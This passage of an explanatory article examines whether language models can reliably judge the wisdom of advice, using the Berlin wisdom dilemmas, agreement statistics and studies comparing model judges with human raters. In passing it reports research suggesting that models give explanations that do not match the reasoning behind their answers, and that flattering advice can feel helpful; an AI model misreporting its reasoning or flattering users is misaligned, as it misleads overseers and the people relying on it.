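# Language models as judges of the wisdom of other models' advice

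## What does it mean for a language model to judge the wisdom of advice?

A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade answers written by other models or by people. Developers began using model judges because human raters are slow and expensive. The early ones graded answers about writing, coding and general knowledge. Psychologists and computer scientists have since proposed that models might also grade wisdom, meaning how soundly an answer handles a problem in someone's life that no calculation can settle.

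Many people already ask chatbots questions they might once have asked a friend or relative. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 68% had asked AI for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Human raters could read only a small fraction of the chatbots' replies.

The *Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994) includes a dilemma that psychologists in Berlin wrote for their research. Joyce, a 60-year-old widow, has just finished a degree in business management and opened her own business. She hears that her son is now alone with two small children. She could give up the business and move in with him, or help him pay for child care.

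Suppose Joyce puts this to two chatbots, the candidates. One firmly tells her to keep the business. It says that she worked hard for it, that paid child care would give her son steady help, and that she would lose both income and friends by moving at sixty. It ends with a budget and a list of steps. Before recommending either choice, the other asks whether her son wants her to come or whether she feels she ought to, and whether the children's mother might return. It suggests a two-week visit before any decision, and a date for her and her son to review the arrangement. Neither reply is foolish, and the judge has to determine which is wiser, or how wise each one is.

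### How a model judge works

The prompts printed in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) show how the whole process works. A program pastes Joyce's request and both replies into a template. The template begins with an instruction to act as an impartial judge and lists the criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must write a short comparison of the two answers, then give a verdict in a fixed format, with one letter for each assistant and another for a tie. It must also ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, though models do not always manage to do so.

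The model writes its comparison and then the letter. The program records the letter, keeps the comparison for anyone who wants to read it, and goes on to the next question. After enough questions, the letters give a win rate for each candidate.

The comparison comes first so that it can influence the verdict. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a comparison written after the verdict could only defend it. Zheng and colleagues count these written rationales as an advantage of model judges because people can inspect them, but a rationale is weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article by psychologists and computer scientists, cites recent work suggesting that models make up explanations that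 do not match the reasoning behind their answers.

In pairwise comparison, the format just described, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. The main alternative is rubric scoring, where the judge grades a single answer against listed criteria. Zheng and colleagues used a simple version, with one overall mark from 1 to 10. A fuller rubric would ask for a separate mark on each criterion.

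The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so six models make 15 pairs and thirty make 435, and showing the judge every pair in both orders doubles the work. Scoring each answer separately takes fewer judgments, but single scores can miss small differences between answers, and they tend to shift when a developer replaces the judge with another model. When the answers are advice, a pairwise verdict shows Joyce which reply is better but not whether either is good enough to act on, which a rubric score is at least meant to assess.

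Later work varies the basic design. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing model judges, includes one judge that names its preferred answer without explanation and another that writes its own reference answer before analysing the two it has to compare. *FairJudge* (2026) reports that the field has grown since 2023 to include models trained specifically as judges and judges that use explicit rubrics.

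The 2023 study was the first systematic test of the practice. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with these raters on 85% of the comparisons without ties, while the raters agreed with one another on 81%. The researchers concluded that model judging could become a standard method. They also showed raters GPT-4's reasoning for judgments the raters had disagreed with. The raters found it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their choice 34% of the time. GPT-4 might persuade people on a coding question because it has spotted a real error, but on Joyce's question it might persuade them only because it argues well.

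The eight MT-Bench categories were writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences, and none covered personal advice. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had combined several qualities into a single measure of helpfulness, and they expected that similar methods could measure honesty and harmlessness with a different prompt. By the same logic, a developer can turn a helpfulness judge into a wisdom judge by editing one sentence of the prompt. Whether the edit changes how the model judges answers has to be tested, and the result depends partly on what "wisdom" means.

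### What "wisdom" covers

The Berlin group began with a dictionary definition of wisdom, "sound judgement and advice in important and uncertain matters of life". To score wisdom, they treated it as a kind of expertise. Baltes and Staudinger (2000) define it as an expert knowledge system about the "fundamental pragmatics of life", that is, the conduct and meaning of a human life. Raters use five criteria to judge how much of this expertise a response shows. The right-hand column below applies each criterion to Joyce, mostly with questions that the 1994 manual gives to the people who train raters.

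| Criterion | What the rater looks for | In Joyce's case |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Broad and detailed knowledge of human nature and the course of life | What a new business demands of its owner; what a separation or a death does to a young family |
| Procedural knowledge | Strategies for deciding, planning and advising | Weighing the costs of each option; knowing whom to consult first |
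| Life-span contextualism | Attention to age, historical period and personal history | Starting a business at 60 is unusual; she is a widow, a mother and a grandmother at once |
| Value relativism | Respect for values other than one's own, within limits | Whether raising grandchildren might matter to her as much as the business does |
| Uncertainty | Recognising what nobody can know, and deciding anyway | Her son may remarry, and she would be living in his house |

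Staudinger and colleagues call a response wise only when it scores high on all five criteria, so the two kinds of knowledge are necessary but not sufficient. The value criterion has a limit, because raters look for the insight that some principles may hold for everyone. The uncertainty criterion also has a limit, because a speaker who uses uncertainty as an excuse not to decide has failed to manage it. So the candidate that answered Joyce with questions does not win automatically, though it does well on uncertainty because it also proposes a visit and a date for review.

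Johnson and colleagues start from the problems. They define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, those that do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation. A problem can be intractable because the values at stake share no common scale, because the choice will change what the person wants, or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. People handle such problems with rules of thumb, stories and analogies, and these often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sound advice on some days. Choosing between them takes what the article calls perspectival metacognition: skills for managing one's own thinking by coordinating different points of view. It names six:

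- intellectual humility, or awareness of what one does and does not know
- scenario flexibility, or considering the different ways a situation could unfold
- context adaptability, or seeing what makes this case like or unlike others
- epistemic deference, or willingness to yield to someone else's expertise
- perspective seeking, or drawing on several points of view
- viewpoint balancing, or recognising and integrating conflicting interests

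The two accounts overlap heavily on context, values and uncertainty, but they differ in a way that matters for grading language models. Two of the five Berlin criteria reward knowledge, which language models have plenty of, so a model could score fairly well on those two without any of the self-management that Johnson and colleagues consider the main weakness of current AI. *What is wisdom, and can it be taught?*, in Knowable Magazine, reports a criticism that applies to both accounts. The sociologist Monika Ardelt thinks that the Berlin group and Igor Grossmann, a lead author on the 2026 article, left out something important by excluding emotional skills. Her own questionnaire includes compassion. The 2026 article acknowledges that metacognition is not the whole of wisdom and that most models of wisdom include concern for others.

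*Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys other starting points. On one reading of Socrates, being wise means not thinking oneself wise. The usual objection is that plenty of people correctly believe they are unwise, and believing it does not make them wise. The same objection applies to a chatbot that adds "I could be mistaken" to every reply. Aristotle's practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about what makes for a good life in general, and he held that nobody could have it without being good. The Stoics went further and identified wisdom with virtue. Some contemporary philosophers take wisdom to be justified belief, knowledge or understanding about how to live well, while others model it on expert skill, such as a firefighter's judgment. Dennis Whitcomb argues that a deeply depressed man who knows how to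 live well but has no wish to do so could still be wise and worth asking for advice.

Whitcomb's view suits a model judge best, because a transcript can show what an adviser knows. If Aristotle or the Stoics are right, no transcript could establish that the adviser is wise, and the judge can only grade the advice. Jason Swartwood argues that practical wisdom is a normative ideal that empirical research alone cannot define, and that psychologists measure something else. If he is right, a model that scored every response as the Berlin raters do would have learned to apply the Berlin criteria, but not necessarily to judge whether advice is wise.

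### How people score reflections on dilemmas

A model that judges wisdom would take over a job that human raters have done since the 1980s. Staudinger and colleagues describe the procedure. Participants first practise thinking aloud by saying everything that crosses their minds while they multiply 24 by 36, name 20 animals and plan a special dinner for eight. Then the interviewer hands them a story such as Joyce's and asks for a plan for the next two to five years. Participants may ask for extra information. The interviewer never supplies it, but the questions count as part of the response. Staff record the session and transcribe it word for word.

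The raters were recruited through newspaper advertisements, often gave advice themselves, and had experience evaluating texts. They do not know who produced a transcript or what the researchers hope to find. Their training starts with about five hours on how to rate. In one exercise, they score seven vehicles from 1 to 7 on how well they would move heavy cargo over long distances. Most people are tempted to rank the vehicles from best to worst, so the trainer explains that each vehicle should be scored against an ideal, regardless of how the others score. The raters then score fairy tales of different lengths, to learn that a short text can be better than a long one. The trainer also warns them against scoring too leniently, avoiding the ends of the scale, letting one text shift the standard for the next, and favoring speakers who resemble them.

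After that the raters split into groups of at least two. Each group receives one criterion at random and learns nothing about the other four until the rating is over. The group discusses Joyce's situation and agrees on what an ideal response would contain for that criterion. This ideal is a 7. The members then rate practice transcripts until their scores match the project's standards. Training for all the criteria takes six to seven days.

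The standard prompt for a model judge covers in a sentence or two what the Berlin raters practised for days. It usually gives one judge all the criteria at once, which the Berlin team avoided so that a good impression on one criterion would not affect the scores on the others. Pairwise comparison also focuses the judge on how two answers compare with each other, the habit that the vehicle exercise was meant to break. A developer could fix much of this by running a separate prompt for each criterion, supplying an ideal response that people have agreed on, and adding a few transcripts with their human scores.

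The difference in material is harder to correct. Berlin raters read transcripts of spontaneous speech and learned to disregard the false starts. Model answers are fluent and well organised whether or not they contain much thought, so a judge has to keep those qualities from influencing its rating.

The human procedure has weaknesses that would also apply to a model using it. Judith Glück, a psychologist who did postdoctoral work with the Berlin group, told Knowable Magazine that people may not act as wisely in real life as they do when discussing a hypothetical case. The raters score what people say about a stranger's problem. This limitation matters less for advice-giving chatbots, since they mostly talk about other people's problems.

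### Why advice is harder to grade than arithmetic

Early model judges were bad at marking mathematics. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with a pair of answers shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked directly. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first and put its solution in the prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3. The reference helped because each problem had a correct answer that GPT-4 could usually find alone, whereas advice has no such answer to check against.

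Joyce's problem has no such answer. A model can still write a reference reply, as one of the judges in *JudgeBench* does, but that reply is another opinion, and a candidate is not wrong just because it differs from it. The ideal response in Berlin is also an opinion, though several people reached it through discussion before they read any of the answers. Some replies to Joyce are plainly bad, but reasonable people will disagree about the decent ones.

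Results also don't quickly show whether advice was wise. If Joyce moves in with her son and he remarries two years later, she may lose both her home and her business, but the advice may still have been sound given what anyone knew at the time. Nobody will ever see how the other choice would have turned out. Users form their own opinions sooner, but they can find advice helpful long before they know where it leads, and flattering advice can feel very helpful. In polling by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family (Christian Daily International, *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*).

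The reasoning behind advice matters as well as the recommendation, whereas in arithmetic the right number is often enough, even if it was a lucky guess. Two advisers might both tell Joyce to keep her business, one because grandmothers should not interfere and the other after working out what she, her son and the children each stand to lose. A grader who looks only at the recommendation would give them the same mark. Johnson and colleagues therefore want tests of wisdom to assess the process as well as the outcome, and to include enough detail to resemble a real situation. They also note that an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons.

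They propose starting from the tasks that psychologists already use. Researchers would write new, detailed dilemmas, present them to AI systems and score the reflections on criteria fixed in advance. The dilemmas must be new because published ones appear in training data. The Joyce dilemma, for example, has been in print since 1994, and a candidate may have read the trainer's notes. Some dilemmas should concern the AI system's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Human raters could do the scoring, or other models could, "if their scores converge".

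The article's argument depends mostly on that condition, but the article states it in only four words. It most naturally means that the models' scores must converge with people's. Agreement among models alone would be a much weaker test, since models trained on similar text could share the same mistakes. The article sets no threshold for convergence. In support, it cites a 2024 study by Stavropoulos and colleagues, who used language models to classify metacognitive and moral content in narratives. That is a narrower task than deciding which of two replies Joyce should trust.

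The same article includes among its open questions whether AI wisdom might one day exceed human wisdom and how people would know if it did. The convergence condition cannot help with the second question, because a judge wiser than its human raters would sometimes be right when it disagreed with them, and its score would not distinguish those cases from its errors.

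## What would show that a model can stand in for human wisdom raters?

Johnson and colleagues would accept models' wisdom scores if the scores converge. To meet that condition, a developer needs a measure of convergence and some idea of how much is enough. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly compared it with human judgment.

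To check a model judge, a developer collects 100 replies to dilemmas like Joyce's and has the model and a human wisdom rater each mark every reply as wise or not wise. How good the judge looks depends heavily on what the developer calculates from those marks.

### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of replies that get the same verdict from both raters. Zheng and colleagues' figures for MT-Bench are of this kind. They include agreement by luck, which can be considerable. Suppose each rater calls 80% of the replies wise, without reading any of them. Both will say "wise" on 64% of the replies (0.8 × 0.8) and "not wise" on another 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree 68% of the time. If two raters with these habits do read the replies and agree on 84%, they have covered half the distance from 68% to 100%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of chance-corrected agreement between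 two raters, expresses this as a number:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each rater had called only half the replies wise, they would agree on 50% by chance, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. Percent agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the raters say "wise". When nearly every reply is decent, kappa can be low even though the raters agree on almost all of them. Two raters who each approve 95% of replies will agree on 90.5% by chance, so 95% observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47.

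Researchers often describe a kappa as "fair" or "substantial", using bands that the statisticians Landis and Koch introduced. Landis and Koch called the bands "clearly arbitrary", as The AGI Company points out on its research site.

Basic kappa also treats every disagreement as equally bad, so on the Berlin scale of 1 to 7, a 6 against a 7 would count the same as a 1 against a 7. Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient, can account for the size of the gap and works with more than two raters. For numerical scores, though, many researchers report a correlation, which shows whether two raters' scores rise and fall together.

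A judge's scores can correlate perfectly with human scores and still be consistently too high or too low. Suppose people give five replies the scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the judge gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, but every score is a point too high. This does no harm if the developer only wants to rank the replies. If the developer plans to release any reply that scores 5 or more, however, the judge will approve three replies instead of two. A constant error like this is easy to remove with anchor ratings, but a developer who looks only at the correlation won't notice it.

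The intraclass correlation, or ICC, does register the error. In the version that measures absolute agreement, it is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + leftover error)

In the example, the replies contribute a variance of 2.5 and the one-point gap between the raters contributes 0.5. There is no leftover error, so the ICC is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. If people had instead scored the replies 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, with the judge still one point higher throughout, the ICC would fall to 0.56, even though the judge's error is the same size. The ICC depends on how varied the replies are, so a researcher can raise it by adding a few terrible ones.

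*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a similar warning about its own results, because the researchers deliberately chose 300 samples of model behavior with spread-out scores, which can inflate correlations. Even so, the correlation between people's average ratings and the judges' ranged from 0.14 for how deferential a model was to 0.60 for how guarded it was, and the intraclass correlations were lower still. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each of the 25 models. A judge might therefore rank chatbots fairly well and still be unreliable about which of two replies someone should trust.

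### The human ceiling

None of these measures has a fixed passing score. A correlation of 0.6 with human scores would be poor for marking arithmetic, but it might be as high as anyone could get for advice, because people disagree with one another. The model's agreement with human raters therefore needs to be compared with how well those raters agree with each other.

The comparison treats each person's score as a shared opinion plus some noise specific to that rater. Averaging over many raters cancels much of the noise. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of ratings of meaning, explains that the single-rater ICC is the expected correlation between two individuals, and the ICC for an average of several raters is the expected correlation between the averages of two groups of that size. Even a judge that reproduced the shared opinion exactly would not correlate perfectly with a noisy average. Its highest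 possible correlation, the noise ceiling, is the square root of that average's ICC.

When human ratings are unreliable, even a perfect judge can have a very low correlation with them. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and the reliability of a single rating was only 0.138. A perfect judge would correlate at about 0.37 with one rater, 0.78 with the average of ten and 0.87 with the average of twenty. Ratings of written interpretations were more reliable in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), with single-rater ICCs of 0.49 to 0.55, but a perfect judge would still correlate at only about 0.7 with one rater.

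Three to five raters per item is standard, but The Decoder reports research finding that this is often too few. Even more raters seem to be needed when items are judged in context. In *SCRIBE*, getting an average rating with a reliability of 0.90 would have taken about 14 raters per item out of context and 25 to 29 in context. Advice is nearly always about somebody's particular situation, so a small panel may be an unreliable standard for testing a model that judges advice.

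Researchers can also make a model judge look better than it is by comparing its correlation with the average human score to the correlation between two individual raters. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) analysed an archive in which about 80 trained raters scored 140 recordings of spoken English, most of them by second-language learners. Any two raters correlated with each other at 0.39 on average, while a single rater correlated with the average of the whole group at 0.62. The same raters produced both figures, and the second is higher because a group average is less noisy than one person's scores.

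A developer gives a judge this advantage by measuring it against the average of several people and then comparing the result with how well individuals correlate with each other. An ordinary human rater tested the same way would score about 0.62 against a supposed human level of 0.39, and would seem to far surpass people. Uehara's automatic fluency scorer, which combines speech timing with one model's rating of the transcript, reached 0.82 against the group average. The fair comparison is with 0.62, and the scorer still does well, agreeing with the average better than 81% of the individual raters did. The noise ceiling was 0.99 because averaging 80 people's ratings removes most of the noise.

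Another fair method is to compare each person with the average of all the others. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) did this with 36 participants and found that a GPT-5 judge correlated with the group better than 29 of them did. The judge tracked the group about as well as the average of two randomly chosen participants. Larger groups of people did much better, so a judge that outperforms most individuals can still be a poor substitute for a panel of ten. Averaging several runs of the judge helped only slightly, presumably because the runs repeat many of the same mistakes.

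In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 sets of human ratings. Where several people had rated each item, they used an individual's agreement with the pooled ratings as the upper bound. GPT-4o, the strongest judge overall, exceeded that bound on recipes (0.78 against 0.65) but reached less than half of it on one set of conversations (0.26 against 0.56). Most scores fell clearly below the bound. The newer models in later studies do better, but their performance still varies from task to task.

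### The Alternative Annotator Test

After comparing a model judge with individual raters, a developer must still decide whether it is close enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a yes-or-no test of whether using the model is at least as good a choice as recruiting another person, after accounting for cost.

1. At least three people rate the same sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the judge rates them too.
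2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher checks whether the judge's rating or the absent person's lies closer to the ratings of everyone else.
3. This gives two shares: how often the judge was at least as close as the person, and how often the person was at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. A one-sided t-test starts from the null hypothesis that the judge's share is no higher than the person's share minus an allowance for cost, called epsilon. If the data reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, the judge wins against that person.
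5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects the results for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Epsilon allows for the fact that a model is cheaper and faster than a person, so a developer might reasonably accept slightly worse ratings from it. Calderon and colleagues suggest an epsilon of 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

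The choice of epsilon can decide whether a judge passes. Suppose three experts rate 100 replies to Joyce, and the judge is compared with each expert in turn on how closely their ratings match those of the other two. In each comparison, the judge is at least as close as the expert on 75 replies, and the expert is at least as close as the judge on 80. The judge wins all three comparisons with an epsilon of 0.2, where each p-value is about 0.01, but none with an epsilon of 0.1, where each is about 0.23. When Calderon and colleagues varied epsilon for four models, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly all failed below 0.05.

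The suggested values of epsilon also suit wisdom ratings poorly. Raters who trained for a week, as the Berlin raters did, are expensive, so a developer could claim the full 0.2. The judge would then be allowed to fall furthest short of human raters where those raters are most skilled. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can justify, and one consideration they name is the consequences of mistakes. For advice on whether to give up a business, that consideration would justify a small epsilon.

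They ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a plain prompt, nearly every model passed on four datasets, including those on restaurant reviews and skin lesions. No model passed on MT-Bench, the benchmark on which GPT-4 had seemed to match people in 2023, and no other prompting method changed that. However, the MT-Bench sample had only about two expert ratings per item, so the failure may partly reflect too few ratings. On a dataset about emotional support for queer young people, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten qualities rated. The failures often involved qualities that require emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

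A model can pass this test by giving nearly everything the same score if the human raters mostly did so too. On one set of summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral, a small model, also gave nearly everything the top score and passed easily, while more discriminating models failed. Across all the qualities rated in that dataset, Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to the rare scores in such cases. A developer testing a judge on chatbot advice might well need this correction, since most of the replies would probably be decent.

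The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which is hard to arrange on a large project. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the test rules out, at the 5% level, an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. For example, if the human raters' alpha is 0.4, their disagreement is 0.6, so the mixed panel's alpha may be up to 0.06 lower.

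Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or in 95 if each judge used its best prompt. The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five prompts gives a judge extra chances to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the model. No judge passed on persuasiveness. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among three people was 0.90, and replacing one of them with the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

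Passing the test means little when the human raters barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Several of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs were below that threshold. Before testing a wisdom judge, a developer has to show that the human raters agree enough about which advice is wise.

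### Rating scales, prompts and the choice of model

A passing result applies only to the model and configuration tested, including the grading scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was highest on the 0–5 scale (intraclass correlation 0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805).

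Results differed much more between tasks than these overall figures show. The table gives ICCs for ratings on the 0–5 scale. The first two columns of figures show how reliable each group's average was, and the last shows how closely the two averages agreed.

| Benchmark | Twelve people | Six models | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.905 |
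| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.862 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.891 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.565 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended answers) | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.517 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.582 |

Li and colleagues call the effect of pooling benchmarks a "reliability illusion". The six models looked almost perfectly consistent overall, at 0.944, because the easier benchmarks dominated the total. On open-ended answers, the category nearest to advice, the models were far less consistent than the twelve people. Part of that gap arises because an average of six raters is noisier than an average of twelve. By the standard formula, twelve similar models would reach about 0.77 on MT-Bench, still well short of the people's 0.90.

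Changing the scale also shifted the models' scores more on open-ended answers. When Li and colleagues compared each model's scores across the three scales, the average ICC was 0.95 for toxicity and 0.74 for MT-Bench. The advice to use 0–5 is less well supported, since only 25 items came from each benchmark and the MT-Bench results were best on 0–10.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined ten models, three prompt lengths and four rating scales into 120 judges, which rated hundreds of sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average judge's scores were off by only 0.11 points overall. But changing the scale alone could move a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points, mostly because judges overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers suspect that the judges treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint.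 Finer scales did slightly better than coarse ones here, which does not fit neatly with the result for 0–5.

In a second task, 60 judges marked answers to 600 difficult exam questions, with the correct answer in front of them. They were right 96.5% of the time on average. But whenever at least 90% of the judges agreed on an item, the researchers took the majority's verdict as the truth, so this figure partly measures agreement among the models.

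With a short prompt, 81% of the errors came from accepting a wrong answer. A long, detailed prompt reduced this to 52% but hardly changed accuracy. Two judges that differed only in the underlying model gave opposite verdicts on 36.5% of the ambiguous items. The choice of model mattered more than any other choice, and asking for less reasoning made no real difference. Averaging three models cut the error in the rating task by more than a third. Wisdom is harder to pin down than sentiment, toxicity or exam answers, and both studies found that the judge's design matters more as the task becomes more subjective.

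### Reliability and validity

If a judge matches trained raters as closely as they match each other, on the right scale, with enough items and a strict epsilon, the developer has shown reliability, meaning that the judge reproduces human ratings. More agreement with raters cannot show validity, meaning that those ratings track wisdom.

Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that people and models may agree because similar biases affect both. If human raters give high marks to any reply that sounds calm and organised, a model that does the same will agree with them closely. Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors that the model and the raters share. Agreement also depends on who the raters are. On numerical ratings, every model that Bavaresco and colleagues tested correlated better with non-experts than with experts, so a developer could raise the measured agreement by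 choosing non-expert raters.

A model can also agree with raters as a whole but disagree with some groups of them. Omar and colleagues studied ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations, dividing the raters into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when compared with all the raters together, but only one passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Respect for other people's values is one of the Berlin criteria, so a model that had learned only the majority's values would judge that part of wisdom poorly.

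Evidence of validity has to come from outside the ratings. Omar and colleagues had such evidence for one dataset of small photographs whose correct labels are known. Eight of the nine judges that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate judges did. The test works where an answer key exists to confirm it, but it cannot supply an answer key for advice. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical ratings, the ideal judge under their test always returns the average of the human scores, so if the raters score confident replies above careful ones, the ideal judge will too.

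## How closely do model judges agree with people about advice?

No published study seems to have had people and model judges score the same pieces of advice for wisdom. The closest is *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024), which Johnson and colleagues cite in support of their convergence condition. It used narratives instead of advice, collected from 347 Canadian and American adults reflecting on a conflict at work. Expert coders and several models, including GPT-4, classified the narratives for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and the search for a compromise. The models agreed with the coders more than 80% of the time. The median kappa across the best models was 0.80, which is high for such vague traits.

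But recognising a trait in a text is easier than deciding how well someone has used it. One of the two best classifiers was a small, older language model trained to detect emotion, with a simple statistical classifier on top, so some of the traits may be visible in the wording alone. Both of the best classifiers did somewhat worse on intellectual humility.

The narratives also came from people. Someone who writes after a quarrel at work that the other person may have had a point has probably thought about it, but chatbots write sentences like that by default. A judge that looks for such sentences could score a reply to Joyce highly for perspective-taking because it mentions her son's feelings, even if the recommendation ignores them.

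The rest of the evidence concerns neighbouring qualities, such as empathy, counselling skill and sound moral reasoning.

### Emotional support

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison. It used 1,000 counselling exchanges in which someone describes a problem, with ten alternative replies to each. One reply came from a person and nine from models instructed to answer like a licensed psychiatrist. Three people with psychiatric training scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, without knowing who had written them. Four model judges scored the same replies: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers left out any scores that a judge gave to its own replies.

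They then averaged each candidate's scores over all the conversations and compared the judges' averages with people's. They calculated two versions of the ICC. The first measures agreement on the scores themselves, and the second ignores any constant error and shows whether a judge ranked the candidates in the same order as people did. The table gives the range across the four judges.

| Quality | People's averages, from worst candidate to best | ICC for order | ICC for scores | Judge's average minus people's |
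|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.07 to 4.51 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 3.32 to 4.76 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Helpfulness | 3.20 to 4.72 | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Empathy | 3.62 to 4.60 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Understanding | 4.07 to 4.89 | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
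| Relevance | 4.08 to 4.89 | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 4.46 to 4.96 | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judge's average score was higher than people's in 26 of the 28 combinations of judge and quality, and the gap was widest for empathy. Subtracting the excess would not fully correct the empathy scores. GPT-4o's average for empathy was 4.78, so it must have given at least three-quarters of the replies a 5, and subtraction cannot separate replies that have the same score.

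Empathy ratings look reliable in the column for order, but the estimates are based on only nine candidates and are very uncertain. For GPT-4o, the 95% confidence interval on empathy runs from 0.33 to 0.89. The intervals for guidance and informativeness were narrower for most judges.

Agreement was lowest on safety and relevance, and Badawi and colleagues conclude that people still have to check those qualities. The safety result is partly statistical, because people gave every candidate an average between 4.46 and 4.96, and so little variation lowers the ICC. Low variation can't fully explain the relevance result. Human averages for relevance and understanding had almost the same spread, yet o4-mini's agreement with people on how to rank the candidates was 0.34 for relevance and 0.87 for understanding.

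Averaging over 1,000 conversations also hides disagreements about single replies. Claude's average relevance score was 0.05 above the human average, but its mean squared error was about 1, so its scores typically differed from the human ones by about a point on a five-point scale.

Some of those errors may be the human raters' rather than the model judges'. The raters spent 5 to 10 minutes on each conversation and its ten replies, which required 70 scores, or roughly one every four to nine seconds. The Berlin raters, by contrast, had days of training and worked on one criterion at a time.

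### Counselling and the experts' own criteria

If judges are weak on some qualities, one remedy is to give them the criteria that experts use. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) tested this on 195 role-played conversations from one German university. A medical student advised a patient worried about a tick bite in 57 conversations and talked to a parent hesitant about vaccinating a baby in 53. In the other 85, a student teacher spoke with a pupil's parent. Experts had given each student an overall mark on a five-level scale.

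The judges were models small enough to run on the university's own computers. They read the transcripts and scored aspects of the conversation from 1 to 5, without seeing the experts' marks. A statistical model fitted to two of the three collections then predicted the experts' marks in the third from those scores.

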